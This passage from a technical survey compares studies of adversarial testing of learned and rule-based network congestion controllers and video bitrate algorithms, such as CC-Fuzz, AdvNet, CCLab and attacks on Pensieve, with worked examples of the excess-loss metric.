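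What is realisable also depends on the attacker. Jin and Apostolaki give the example of an invalid sequence in which TCP acknowledges a packet before the sender has sent it. An honest receiver never does this, but the client that Navarre and Bonaventure used against QUIC servers sometimes did.

Controllers are harder to analyse than classifiers in this respect. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) discuss Sage, a congestion controller that was trained on recordings of hand-written controllers and whose observation has 69 entries. A standard attack can raise Sage's readings for delivery rate and loss together until they describe a link that is fully used and dropping many packets from its queue, yet uncongested. Hè and colleagues say that no real bottleneck queue can produce this state.

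An on-path attacker could come close, though. If the sender transmits at twice the link's speed and the attacker discards half the packets before they reach the bottleneck, the link is full, the loss rate is 50% and the queue is empty. The obstacle is getting the sender to transmit that fast. The attacker also cannot plan the whole packet sequence in advance, as one could plan an input to a classifier, because the controller reacts to each change.

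Chen and colleagues accept that changing the minimum RTT directly would require access to the measuring software. They use such changes to test how much a controller depends on one signal. A QUIC receiver could realistically do something similar by misreporting how long it held an acknowledgement, although this would alter the adjusted RTT and not the minimum.

### Excess loss

An attacker who drops every packet reduces any controller's throughput to zero. If an experiment ranked network conditions purely by how badly the controller did, outages would come out on top, and the result would reveal nothing about the controller. A more useful measure is excess loss, the gap between a reference and the controller under test (the target) on the same conditions:

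excess loss(e) = J(reference; e) − J(target; e)

Here J is the total reward, throughput or QoE over the sequence e. Hè and colleagues call this quantity regret. In their example, Sage got 94% less throughput than BBR on a fast link with intermittent losses. The failure was avoidable, since BBR coped with the same link.

For a worked example, take a player with 8 seconds of video in its buffer, on a 2 Mbps connection. Chunks last 4 seconds and the last one was at 1,850 kbps. The score is the simplest of the QoE formulas that Mao and colleagues used, in which a second of stalling costs 4.3 points. The next chunk would score as follows:

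| Bitrate (kbps) | Download (s) | Stall (s) | Quality | Stall charge | Switching charge | QoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1,850 | 3.7 | 0 | 1.85 | 0 | 0 | 1.85 |
| 2,850 | 5.7 | 0 | 2.85 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 4,300 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 4.30 | 2.58 | 2.45 | −0.73 |

If false readings lead the player to fetch the 4,300 kbps chunk, the player's excess loss is 1.85 − (−0.73) = 2.58. This equals the stall penalty, because the 2.45-point penalty for switching cancels the 2.45 points gained for higher quality.

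Suppose instead that the attacker throttles the connection to 0.1 Mbps. Even at the lowest bitrate, 300 kbps, the next chunk takes 12 seconds to download and playback stalls for 4 seconds. The score is 0.3 − 17.2 − 1.55 = −18.45, and every other bitrate would do worse. By raw damage, this attack is far more serious than the one in which the player loses 2.58 points. But its excess loss is zero if the player picks 300 kbps, the best available choice. Excess loss measures how much of the harm is due to the controller's decisions, so a network operator worried about outages also needs the raw figure.

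Scoring a single chunk leaves out the effect on the next one. After the stall the player has only 4 seconds in its buffer, and its best move is to return to 1,850 kbps, which incurs another switching penalty of 2.45 points and scores −0.60. The two chunks together score −1.33. Over two chunks, the best choice becomes moving up to 2,850 kbps and staying there, which scores 1.85 + 2.85 = 4.70 without a stall, so the excess loss is 6.03. Compared with staying at 1,850 kbps for both chunks, which scores 3.70, the excess loss is 5.03.

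The choice of reference matters even more when the attacker changes the network. If the last several downloads ran at 5 Mbps and the attacker cut the connection to 2 Mbps just as the player requested a chunk at 4,300 kbps, the player's readings were all accurate and its choice was sensible. The excess loss is still 2.58 relative to an optimum calculated from the whole bandwidth sequence, which would have avoided the stall, but it is zero relative to another ABR algorithm that made the same choice. *AdvNet* makes a similar point about congestion control, that no sender can be expected to use a sudden rise in bandwidth immediately. Comparing the target with another working controller avoids penalising it for failing to predict such changes.

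Real controllers used as references may all do badly at once. Hè and colleagues run several (BBR, Cubic and NewReno for congestion control) and use whichever does best on each sequence as the reference. The best of the three cannot beat the true optimum, so the measured gap can understate the distance to it. The search for bad conditions may also miss the worst ones. For both reasons, a reported worst case is a lower bound on the real one.

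### Searching for bad conditions

Finding a controller's weaknesses becomes an optimisation problem when excess loss is the score. In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls network conditions. Its goal was to find conditions under which a protocol performs badly although good performance is feasible. They applied this method to video streaming and congestion control, and used the generated conditions to make learned protocols more robust. This early work used simulation and compared protocols with a model of the best possible performance.

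*CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate sequences (500 in the paper's tests) and builds the next generation by altering and combining the better ones. In one mode, the algorithm varies when the bottleneck link can transmit packets, roughly as an attacker on the path could. In the other, the link runs at a constant speed and the algorithm decides when competing packets arrive, as an attacker with a competing flow would.

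Ray and Seshan's CC-Fuzz excludes trivial attacks by restricting the network conditions rather than by using a reference controller. The link always carries the same total number of packets, and a recursive rule keeps its rate over longer periods between half and twice the average. When searching for low utilisation, CC-Fuzz scores each run by its average throughput over the worst fifth of the time windows. For competing traffic, the score also includes a penalty for each packet sent, which favours small, well-timed disturbances over floods.

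On a simulated 12 Mbps link, the search found a sequence that made BBR stall permanently. Ray and Seshan traced the stall to the way BBR counts round trips. After a timeout, the sender may resend a packet whose original acknowledgement is still on its way. When that acknowledgement arrives, BBR attributes it to the new copy and ends its measuring round too early. As a result, older, higher bandwidth samples drop out of BBR's ten-round memory sooner.

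The algorithm also rediscovered a known attack on Reno, in which short bursts of traffic coincide with the sender's attempts to recover. The sender keeps timing out, even though the attacker sends little traffic on average. For Cubic, the algorithm found a bug that exists only in the simulator's version. In simulation, the same sequence always gives the same result, but the test covers a re-implementation rather than the code people run.

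### AdvNet and the Linux controllers

*AdvNet* tests the real Linux code over an emulated link. It too uses a genetic algorithm, but describes a network by a short list of bandwidths, latencies and durations plus a buffer size, where CC-Fuzz specifies the moments at which individual packets can leave. The shorter description makes for an easier search. *AdvNet* compared the two with the same algorithm and time budget, scoring each sequence by how far the controller's throughput fell short of the available bandwidth:

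| Target | Shortfall with AdvNet's description | Shortfall with CC-Fuzz's description |
|---|---|---|
| BBR | 79% | 14% |
| Cubic | 46% | 30% |
| Vegas | 85% | 27% |
| Reno | 41% | 29% |

The comparison covers only this one design choice, because the code for CC-Fuzz was unavailable and the researchers rebuilt that part of it. But it shows how strongly a controller's apparent robustness depends on the search. Someone who had tried only the second description might have concluded that BBR was the most robust of the four.

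When comparing a target with another controller, *AdvNet* divides the excess loss by the larger of the two results:

score = (reference − target) ÷ max(reference, target)

A score of 0 means the target and the reference did equally well, and 0.8 means the reference did five times as well. The ratio works for throughput, which is never negative, but not for QoE, which can be negative. If the reference scores −0.5 and the target −1, the formula gives −1, which wrongly puts the target ahead. The plain difference between the two scores is safer for video.

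When real code is run, small timing differences make the score vary from run to run. Picking the sequence with the highest observed score therefore tends to pick a lucky run. Suppose 200 sequences all had a true score of 0.50, with normally distributed noise that had a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest observed score would probably exceed 0.75, but repeating that sequence would give 0.50 on average.

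*AdvNet* deals with this in two ways. During the search, it runs each sequence several times and takes the median. It then spends the last tenth of its time retesting the 25 best candidates, discarding the half with the lowest averages after each round until no more than five remain, and uses the remaining time on those. This final selection raised the score of the chosen sequence by 26%. The genetic algorithm beat random guessing by only 23% on average, which suggests that bad conditions for these controllers are not especially rare.

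The largest experiment compared 17 controllers from the Linux kernel. Each served as the target with each of the other 16 as the reference, giving 272 pairings. *AdvNet* tested every pairing twice, once scoring throughput alone and once giving throughput and delay equal weight, and found adverse conditions in 448 of the 544 cases (82%). Each controller did substantially worse than at least one other under some conditions. In the remaining 96 cases, two hours of searching found no adverse conditions, but this doesn't prove that none exist.

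The size of the gap varied a lot, and a large gap did not always indicate a flaw. When the score measured only throughput, Vegas scored above 0.9 against every reference, mostly because it deliberately gives up throughput to keep queues short, a benefit the score did not count. BBR scored above 0.8 against every reference in the same test because of a bug. When the score also included delay, only 6 of the 16 references exposed a large weakness in BBR.

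The bug appeared when latency stayed high for about a second and then dropped sharply. Later packets overtook earlier ones, and the sender resent a packet that was merely late. When both copies arrived, the receiving kernel failed to update its acknowledgement number and kept requesting data it already had, until BBR timed out. The fault was in Linux's handling of acknowledgements, and BBR's steady pacing happened to trigger it. The search did not find the fault in the newer kernel from Google's BBR team, which the researchers used to test BBRv3.

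*AdvNet* also compared versions of BBR. Under some conditions, version 1 achieved more than five times the throughput of version 3. The paper gives no details of those conditions, including how long they lasted. Duration matters because a short test can make a slow increase in rate look like a lasting failure. In another sequence, which the paper does describe, version 3 stayed slow for the whole test while Cubic sped up quickly, but in a longer run version 3 gradually approached higher rates.

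Fairness changed in the opposite direction. When Cubic and BBR version 1 shared a link under one set of conditions, Cubic got 12 times as much throughput as BBR. When version 3 replaced version 1, BBR got 11.6 times as much as Cubic. For this kind of test, *AdvNet* scores the competing flow's throughput rather than the target's.

All 17 controllers in the large experiment are rule-based, as are both versions of BBR. The experiment provides no direct evidence about Orca or Sage, but it shows that large, avoidable failures are also common in hand-written controllers, including some that have been part of Linux for years.

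## Experiments on learned congestion controllers

Hand-written controllers also fail. For each of 17 hand-written controllers, *AdvNet* found conditions under which that controller did far worse than at least one other. An experiment can therefore show that learned controllers are more fragile only if it also tests a hand-written one under the same conditions. Some of the most alarming figures come from experiments that did not make this comparison.

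In *Good Learning, Bad Performance* (2022), Yang, Cao and colleagues attacked congestion control systems based on reinforcement learning, reducing average throughput by about 50%, raising latency more than 36-fold and increasing packet loss by 45%. A congestion controller's observation exists only inside the sender, so the attacker had to estimate it from outside before choosing a disturbance that would lead the policy to a bad action. This is harder than attacking an image classifier, whose input the attacker can usually see, but more realistic than assuming the attacker can read the controller's observation.

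The size of the damage is hard to judge from these figures. On the 40-millisecond path from the earlier example, with a buffer of twice the bandwidth-delay product, a full queue can only triple the RTT. Raising the RTT 36-fold, to 1.44 seconds, would require a far larger buffer or a delay that the attacker adds directly. But if latency means queuing delay alone, a rise from 1 to 36 milliseconds would be enough, and many users would not notice it. The loss figure is also ambiguous, since 45% more loss could mean a rise from 1% to 1.45% or from 1% to 46%.

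Throughput and latency both got worse, which suggests a more serious problem than excess caution, since a sender that is merely too cautious wastes bandwidth but keeps the queue short. Some of the damage may come directly from the disturbance, because delaying or dropping packets slows any sender. Running Cubic or BBR through the same disturbance would show how much more performance the learned controller loses. The headline figures cover only learned controllers, so they show that these can fail badly under attack, but not that a rule-based controller would have performed adequately.

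### Small errors in Orca's delay reading

Orca can perform poorly without an attacker. In the *C3* paper, Yang, Saxena and colleagues tested Orca on an artificial bandwidth trace where it normally used most of the link's capacity. They added random noise of up to ±5% to the queuing delay supplied to the policy, so a true delay of 10 milliseconds could appear as anything from 9.5 to 10.5. Errors of this size arise naturally, for example when acknowledgements queue on the return path.

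About 11 seconds into the trace, the noisy readings still showed a nearly empty queue, which should have led Orca to enlarge its window. Instead, Orca kept the window small and left much of the link idle. Given very similar readings without the noise, it set a larger window. Yang, Saxena and colleagues warn that small errors of this kind can compound over successive decisions, which is plausible because each decision affects the measurements used for the next.

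On a second artificial trace, Orca failed even without noise. Cubic, which makes the fine adjustments inside Orca, computed a window of more than 100 packets, but Orca's policy repeatedly cut it to fewer than 50. By Orca's formula, each such cut requires a policy output below −0.5. The queue was short and bandwidth was available, so Cubic's unmodified window would have been better.

Yang, Saxena and colleagues used these two traces as illustrations when arguing for their own replacement for Orca. Their broader noise test covered 18 artificial traces and four recordings from real networks, with five runs on each. The noise reduced Orca's utilisation by up to 18%. Their own controller, which they trained to limit its response to such errors and later renamed Canopy, lost at most 2%. On some traces the noise helped Orca, apparently by moving it away from a poor decision.

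The same paper compares Orca with Cubic, Vegas and BBR in other tests, but its noise test includes only Orca and C3. Adding Cubic would have shown little, because Cubic responds to loss and would have ignored a false delay reading. A fair comparison of learned and rule-based controllers needs to distort a measurement that both use.

### CCLab and the choice of what to damage

For this reason, Chen and colleagues based their first CCLab experiments on the minimum RTT, which Orca, Canopy, BBR and Vegas all use. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate adversary for each controller. At every step, the adversary observed the network state and altered the minimum RTT that the controller was about to read, without changing the controller's code.

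Chen and colleagues ran the tests on Mahimahi, an emulator that carries real packets from real controller software over an artificial link. A trace determines when the link may release each packet, so the bandwidth can vary over time. They set the link delay to 10 milliseconds and the buffer to twice the bandwidth-delay product. They reused the 18 artificial traces from the *C3* work, training each adversary on four and testing it three times on each of the other 14. They also tested on three recorded traces from mobile networks.

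Their first adversary simply received the negative of the reward that Orca and Canopy use in training. It hurt the controllers in different ways. Orca and Canopy suffered mainly from longer queues, whereas BBR and Vegas lost a lot of utilisation but had shorter queues than before. The second result is hard to call damage, because any sender can shorten the queue by sending less. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a new reward for each step:

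adversary's reward = −U + P

U is the utilisation. P is a fixed penalty, −α, if the queuing delay is below a threshold τ both in the latest step and on average over the last few steps (five, for example). Otherwise P is 0. The threshold is the same controller's average queuing delay without an adversary, which would be 4.3 milliseconds for Orca on the artificial traces. An adversary that halves Orca's utilisation receives the penalty if the queuing delay drops to 2 milliseconds, but not if it stays at 5 milliseconds. The penalty makes a fall in utilisation much easier to interpret, since it does not come with a shorter queue.

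But the rule gives the adversary no more reward for a queuing delay of 50 milliseconds than for one of 5, so training doesn't push it to make the queue very long. Long queues were the weakness that the first adversary had exposed in Orca and Canopy. Chen and colleagues' conclusions about robustness are therefore conclusions about utilisation. They defend the rule by arguing that most TCP applications transfer data in bulk and depend more on bandwidth than on delay, and that queuing delay is usually tiny compared with the RTT. The first argument is sensible for file downloads, but the second doesn't fit their later results, in which queuing delays exceeded 60 milliseconds on a link with a delay of 10.

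### False minimum RTTs

With the new reward, the average utilisation (in %) was as follows:

| Controller | Artificial traces, undisturbed | Minimum RTT altered by up to 5% | Altered by up to 50% | Recorded traces, undisturbed | Altered by up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 81.4 | 80.5 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 78.9 |
| Canopy | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| BBR | 81.5 | 76.9 | 66.8 | 90.1 | 83.1 |
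| Vegas | 70.9 | 70.8 | 60.3 | 80.0 | 68.5 |

With the wider limit on the artificial traces, utilisation fell by about 8 percentage points for Orca, 3 for Canopy, 15 for BBR and 11 for Vegas. Chen and colleagues write these percentage-point falls as percentages. Relative to each controller's starting utilisation, the falls are 9%, 3%, 18% and 15%. The controllers rank in the same order on both measures, and the two learned ones, Orca and Canopy, lost less utilisation than BBR and Vegas.

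On the recorded traces, the learned controllers' performance also fell less under attack. However, BBR under attack used 83.1% of the link, almost exactly what Orca used without an attack, and their queuing delays were similar (31 and 29 milliseconds). An operator choosing between the two for these networks would therefore have little reason to prefer Orca just because its performance fell less.

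Averages can also hide increases in the longest delays. When the minimum RTT was off by no more than 5%, Orca's utilisation on the artificial traces hardly changed, but its 95th-percentile queuing delay, the level it exceeded only 5% of the time, rose from 12.5 to 19 milliseconds.

The larger problem is that each controller uses the same false number differently. BBR's estimate of the bandwidth-delay product is proportional to it. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), the draft specification of BBR's third version, normally allows a window of twice that estimate, which is 320 packets in the earlier 48 Mbps example. If the adversary halves the reading, the window drops to 160 packets. That is just enough to fill a steady link, but it leaves no slack when the bandwidth suddenly rises, as it repeatedly did on these traces.

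Vegas depends on the number even more directly. According to *Newer TCP Implementations*, a textbook chapter, Vegas estimates how many of its packets are waiting in the queue as

window × (1 − minimum RTT ÷ current RTT)

and tries to keep the answer at a handful of packets, typically no more than four to six. With a window of 160 packets, an empty queue and a minimum RTT that reads 20 milliseconds instead of 40, the formula gives 80 waiting packets where there are none. Vegas would respond by removing one packet from its window every round trip. If the false reading lasted, it would settle at about 12 packets and use less than a tenth of the link.

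Vegas lost far less than that in the experiment, probably in part because the penalty for short queues discouraged the adversary from holding Vegas at such a small window. The penalty didn't work perfectly, since Vegas's average queuing delay still dropped from 2.9 to 2.7 milliseconds.

In Orca, the minimum RTT is one of several inputs, and the policy can only rescale a window that Cubic has calculated without it. Orca may therefore have lost less performance because it depends little on the minimum RTT, not because it handles false data well. The test would not have affected plain Cubic, which ignores the minimum RTT. A test that falsified packet losses could rank the controllers very differently.

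BBR's sensitivity does look real, however. Chen and colleagues also tried random changes to the minimum RTT, and BBR's utilisation fell by about 9 points on both kinds of trace. On the recorded traces, this was a larger fall than the trained adversary caused, because random changes could also shorten the queue, and BBR's queuing delay fell by almost half. Orca's utilisation rose by one or two points.

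Chen and colleagues do not present any of this as a realistic attack, only as a test of which signals a controller depends on.

### Hostile bandwidth

In a second set of experiments, the adversary varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps instead of altering the readings. Chen and colleagues consider this more realistic, although here too they don't assume a deliberate attacker.

The limit on how fast the bandwidth could change was loose. The absolute change in bandwidth from one step to the next, averaged over a sliding window of steps, had to stay at or below 48 Mbps. A link that alternated between 1 and 49 Mbps at every step would satisfy this limit.

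The test covered Orca, Canopy and four rule-based controllers: Cubic, Vegas, Illinois and LP. Illinois responds to both loss and delay. LP, short for low priority, is for background transfers and is supposed to use only the bandwidth that other traffic leaves over. BBR was not in this test. For each of the six controllers, Chen and colleagues generated several hostile traces, kept the one that hurt it most, and then ran all six controllers on it. As a baseline they used ten random traces that obeyed the same limits. The table gives utilisation in %:

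| Controller | Random traces | Trace aimed at this controller | Worst of the six traces | Worst trace was aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | Illinois |
| Canopy | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | Canopy |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | Vegas |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | Vegas |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | Vegas |
| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | Canopy |

Orca lost 12 points between the first column and the worst trace, and Canopy lost 7, while the rule-based controllers lost 17 to 30. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that learned controllers are more robust.

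The gap between controllers depends heavily on the choice of trace. On the traces aimed at them, Orca lost 10.1 points and Cubic 7.7. LP, which had the largest loss in the worst-case comparison, lost 10.2, about the same as Orca. Canopy lost the least, 7.0 points, but this is close to Cubic's loss.

For four of the six controllers, a trace aimed at a different controller did more harm than the one aimed at them. Chen and colleagues note that queues were often shorter in these cases, which probably helped to lower utilisation further. Cubic's queuing delay, for example, was 44 milliseconds on its own trace and 15 on the one aimed at Vegas. Even the shorter delay was above Cubic's delay on the random traces, so the adversary aimed at Cubic could have chosen the same bandwidths. It did not find this trace, which would have lowered Cubic's utilisation by another 11 points. The adversary aimed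 at LP did not find one that would have lowered LP's utilisation by more than 19 further points.

These adversaries therefore did not find the worst conditions, and some fell much further short than others. A controller with a small loss may be robust, or its adversary may have searched badly. The same difficulty arose in *AdvNet*, where BBR looked robust under one description of the network and very weak under another. The transfer between controllers also matters for security, because an attacker who doesn't know which controller a sender uses can still do a lot of damage.

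### Orca and the Cubic inside it

Orca is Cubic with a learned policy on top, so a comparison of the two comes close to isolating what the policy contributes. Chen and colleagues report results for both on all six hostile traces:

| Trace aimed at | Orca's utilisation (%) | Cubic's utilisation (%) | Orca's queuing delay (ms) | Cubic's queuing delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 85.5 | 95.4 | 61.5 | 51.3 |
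| Cubic | 85.5 | 86.8 | 72.4 | 43.9 |
| Vegas | 90.9 | 75.7 | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| Canopy | 90.1 | 76.7 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Illinois | 83.5 | 81.0 | 22.4 | 19.8 |
| LP | 93.4 | 87.1 | 17.4 | 14.2 |

The policy raised utilisation on four traces, by up to 15 points, and lowered it on two. It lengthened the queue on all six.

The first row gives the best evidence of a weakness in Orca's learned component. Orca's queuing delay was 61.5 milliseconds on that trace, compared with 12.7 on the random traces. Much of the increase came from the trace itself. A queue of 160 packets drains in 40 milliseconds at 48 Mbps but takes almost two seconds at 1 Mbps, so a sudden drop in bandwidth causes a long delay whatever the sender does next. Cubic's delay also rose steeply, from 12.3 to 51.3 milliseconds. But Cubic, Illinois and LP all beat Orca on this trace in both utilisation and delay. Illinois's utilisation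 was 10 percentage points higher than Orca's, and its queue was slightly shorter. Part of Orca's failure was therefore avoidable by the standard of excess loss.

Averaged over all six traces, the results support Chen and colleagues. Compared with the random traces, Orca lost 7.4 points and Canopy 4.0, while the rule-based controllers lost between 10.7 and 12.8. However, four of the six traces were aimed at rule-based controllers. On the two aimed at Orca and Canopy, Canopy kept its lead over the rule-based controllers, with an average loss of 4.5 points. Orca's lead mostly disappeared, as its average loss of 7.8 points was between those of Vegas (6.8) and Cubic (8.5). These averages come from only two traces, so they are weak evidence.

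Chen and colleagues think learned controllers help when bandwidth keeps changing because they respond faster. They had first suspected that these controllers adjust their windows more smoothly, but on the trace aimed at Canopy, Orca's window changed about 36 times as much from step to step as Cubic's. Orca's window rose and fell with the bandwidth, whereas Cubic's followed it only loosely.

Their case study of LP shows how a slow response can leave a link underused. In the trace aimed at LP, the bandwidth repeatedly rises and falls. LP keeps enlarging its window by about one packet per round trip and doesn't slow down enough when the bandwidth drops, so a few more packets stay in the queue after each cycle. Eventually the smoothed delay crosses LP's threshold. LP treats this as congestion and halves its window, or in severe cases cuts it to one packet. If the window drops from 160 packets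 to 80 and the RTT is 40 milliseconds, LP needs 80 round trips, or 3.2 seconds, to recover. Orca's policy can quadruple Cubic's window in one decision, and Orca used 93% of the link on the same trace.

LP is designed to give way at the first sign of other traffic, but here it gave way to a queue of its own packets. Its 30-point loss on the worst trace matters to anyone who uses it, but is weak evidence about rule-based controllers that are meant to compete for bandwidth.

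Quick reactions are probably only part of the explanation. Illinois and LP varied their windows by similar amounts on the trace aimed at Canopy, yet LP lost almost twice as many points as Illinois. The learned controllers also queued more packets. Canopy had the longest queue on all six hostile traces, and Orca came second on five and tied with Illinois on the other. A link cannot go idle while packets are waiting for it, so a longer queue protects utilisation when bandwidth suddenly rises. This trade-off is reasonable for a file transfer, but the extra delay is part of the damage for a video call or anyone else sharing the link.

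The experiments also cover a narrow range of learned controllers. Canopy is a version of Orca with a different training objective, and both have a layer of Cubic underneath. The experiments did not include Sage or Aurora, which has no hand-written rules beneath it.

### When the path itself gets longer

CCLab's bandwidth tests kept the link delay constant. Chen and colleagues expected changes in delay to matter less than changes in bandwidth and left tests of varying delay for future work. Experiments by Mazilu and colleagues, who used no adversary, suggest that Orca would have performed worse if the delay had also varied.

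Cubic and BBRv3 did best in a test that changed the bandwidth (1 to 100 Mbps) and base RTT (20 to 200 milliseconds) every ten seconds. Over 50 runs, Sage had the lowest average throughput, and Astraea, another learned controller, reached less than half the optimum. In one run, Orca's sending rate collapsed when the base RTT jumped, and ten seconds later Orca failed to respond to a large increase in bandwidth.

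Mazilu and colleagues again blame the reliance on the lowest RTT and highest bandwidth seen so far. If the base RTT rises from 20 to 100 milliseconds because traffic has moved to a longer route, a controller that still uses 20 as its minimum will treat the other 80 milliseconds as queueing delay and slow down, although the queue is empty. This doesn't affect Cubic, which doesn't use delay. BBR does use it, but in the specification by Cardwell and colleagues it discards its minimum after ten seconds, so the mistake can't last. Orca's training probably made the problem worse because, according to Mazilu and colleagues, the base RTT never changed during training.

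When they instead varied random loss between 0 and 5% and kept the base RTT at 100 milliseconds, Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better than before, while Cubic and BBRv3 did worse. Repeated losses held Cubic's rate down, and BBRv3's rate collapsed because the average loss was above the 2% it tolerates.

These results suggest that an on-path attacker would slow Orca more effectively by delaying packets for longer, and Cubic or BBRv3 more effectively by dropping a few percent of packets at random. Neither kind of controller is more resistant than the other to both attacks.

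### Why the studies disagree

A reader who saw only the attack by Yang, Cao and colleagues would think learned controllers very fragile, and one who saw only CCLab would think them the safer choice. The studies measured different things:

| Study | What changed | How the changes were chosen | What the main figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Cao and colleagues | Disturbances based on an estimate of the observation | By an attacker | Average throughput, latency and loss |
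| Yang, Saxena and colleagues | Queuing-delay reading, by up to 5% | At random | Largest loss of utilisation on any trace |
| Chen and colleagues, first test | Minimum RTT reading, by up to 5% or 50% | By a trained adversary | Average utilisation over 14 traces |
| Chen and colleagues, second test | Bandwidth | By a trained adversary | Utilisation on the worst of six traces |
| Mazilu and colleagues | Bandwidth, along with base RTT or loss | At random | Throughput over 50 runs |

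The results that appear to conflict most are those on Orca's response to small errors. Yang, Saxena and colleagues found that random noise of 5% in the queuing delay reduced Orca's utilisation by up to 18%. In CCLab, an adversary limited to 5% of the minimum RTT reduced it by about 1%, even though its changes could be larger in absolute terms. For example, if the minimum RTT is 40 milliseconds and the queue adds 4 milliseconds, 5% is 0.2 milliseconds of the queuing delay but 2 milliseconds of the minimum RTT.

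Averaging could account for most of the difference. If Orca lost 18% on one of 14 traces and nothing on the other 13, its average loss would be 1.3%, close to what Chen and colleagues measured. Both results can be correct, and Orca may usually ignore small errors but occasionally react very badly to them. An attacker would look for those occasions, so the loss on the worst trace matters more for security. The average is more useful for estimating how much ordinary measurement error will reduce performance.

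The studies may not have tested the same Orca model. Yang, Saxena and colleagues trained their own copy and kept the best of several saved versions, while Mazilu and colleagues used the model that Orca's designers had released. Two neural networks with the same design and training method can still end up with different weights, so an input that one handles well may make the other fail.

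## Attacks on learned bitrate selection, during playback and during training

An attacker can make a learned ABR algorithm such as Pensieve choose poor bitrates in two ways. During playback, the attacker can interfere with the trained policy's measurements without changing the policy itself. During training, the attacker can tamper with the data or model updates that shape the policy, so that it later chooses poor bitrates even when its measurements are correct. Interference during playback harms only the sessions the attacker can reach, but a corrupted model can harm anyone who receives it.

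### Small changes to Pensieve's inputs

An undergraduate thesis from Princeton, *Robustifying Neural Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms Against Noisy and Adversarial Network Conditions* (2025), tested interference during playback in Pensieve's standard simulation environment. The adversary added small errors to Pensieve's inputs, such as past throughput and the buffer level, to cause rebuffering. According to the abstract, changes of at most 5 to 10% in these inputs made rebuffering 5 to 10 times as long.

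The thesis used two methods to search for harmful changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs the policy's weights. With them, an attacker can calculate whether raising or lowering each input slightly would push the output towards a harmful choice, such as a bitrate that the connection cannot sustain. PGD moves every input a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have left the permitted range, and repeats. In its usual form, each step is

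s ← clip(s + η × sign(∂D/∂s))

where s is the list of changes, D is a measure of harm, η is the step size and clip enforces the limit. If the limit is 10%, a throughput reading of 2 Mbps has to stay between 1.8 and 2.2 Mbps, so a step that took it to 2.3 would end at 2.2.

An attacker using Bayesian optimisation needs only to observe the policy's behaviour. The attacker tries a set of changes, runs the player with each and records how long playback stalls. They then fit a statistical model to these results, which predicts the stalling for untried changes and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Next, they try changes with long predicted stalls or high uncertainty, and update the model with the results.

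Bayesian optimisation caused up to 20% more rebuffering than PGD, although it had less information about the policy. A likely reason is that PGD follows the network's output for the current decision, while Bayesian optimisation can score an attack by the stalls it causes, including those several chunks later. Keeping the weights secret would therefore not be enough to protect a policy. The attacker would still need to feed it chosen inputs and observe the results, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a live service, where a trial may take a whole viewing session.

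An error of 10% can matter this much because its effects add up. The player from the earlier example has 8 seconds of video in its buffer and a steady 2 Mbps connection, so it never stalls at 1,850 kbps. If false readings lead it to request 2,850 kbps, each four-second chunk takes 5.7 seconds to download and the buffer shrinks by 1.7 seconds. Playback continues through the first two downloads, stalls for 1.1 seconds during the third, and stalls for 1.7 seconds during each later one at that bitrate.

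A sensible policy would choose a lower bitrate as the buffer shrinks. The adversary cannot hide the shrinking buffer, because a 10% limit lets it report 4.6 seconds as 5.1 seconds at most. If stalls still multiply, the policy probably reacts too strongly to small differences in its other inputs, or too weakly to the buffer.

How much a five- to tenfold increase in stalling matters depends on the starting level. Many viewers would tolerate a tenfold rise from 0.1 seconds of stalling per minute to one second, but few would tolerate a rise from 1.3 seconds to 13. The figures also cover only Pensieve, so they don't show how much better a hand-written rule would do. A rule that uses only the buffer level would ignore false throughput readings. If every reading were up to 10% too high, a rule that averages recent throughput would overestimate it by at most 10%, although even that could make the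 rule choose the next higher bitrate.

### Which inputs an attacker on the network can reach

The Princeton thesis let its adversary change the observation directly. An attacker on the network path has to act through real downloads, and can influence only some of the 25 inputs that Zangooei and colleagues list:

| Input | Count | Influence of an on-path attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput for each of the last eight chunks | 8 | Can lower it by slowing downloads |
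| Download time for each of the last eight chunks | 8 | Can lengthen it |
| Seconds of video in the buffer | 1 | Can reduce it by slowing downloads |
| Size of the next chunk at each bitrate | 6 | None if the connection is encrypted |
| Chunks left in the video | 1 | None |
| Bitrate of the last chunk | 1 | Only by influencing the player's previous choice |

An on-path attacker can easily slow a download by 5 or 10%, but can only shift the player's readings towards a slower connection and an emptier buffer. A player that interprets these readings correctly should choose a lower bitrate, which reduces picture quality but makes stalls less likely. To cause stalls through false readings, an attacker would usually want the connection to look faster than it is. Pensieve might choose a higher bitrate in response to some slow readings, since its training does not rule this out, but an attacker would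 have to find such readings and produce them with real packets, in consistent combinations.

Someone who controls the viewer's device could alter any input to the bitrate algorithm, but could also stop the video. If the algorithm runs on the server, the player has to report its buffer level, and a modified player could report a false one. In most systems, a false report would harm only the person who modified the player.

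A more practical attack on the path, described earlier, leaves every reading correct but throttles the connection just after the player requests a large chunk. The adversary that Gilad and colleagues trained for video streaming also worked by changing network conditions. *AdvNet*, by several of the same researchers, extends that work but covers only congestion control and leaves other applications to future research. Video streaming therefore still lacks a comparison as broad as *AdvNet*'s comparison of 17 congestion controllers.

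The thesis's results are best read as a test of Pensieve's sensitivity to measurement error. Throughput measurements are commonly off by 5 to 10% even without an attacker, so it is a concern that errors of this size can multiply Pensieve's stalls. But random errors will rarely combine as harmfully as errors selected by a search, so the five- to tenfold increase in stalls doesn't predict how Pensieve would perform on an ordinary noisy connection.

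### Pensieve in the Puffer trial

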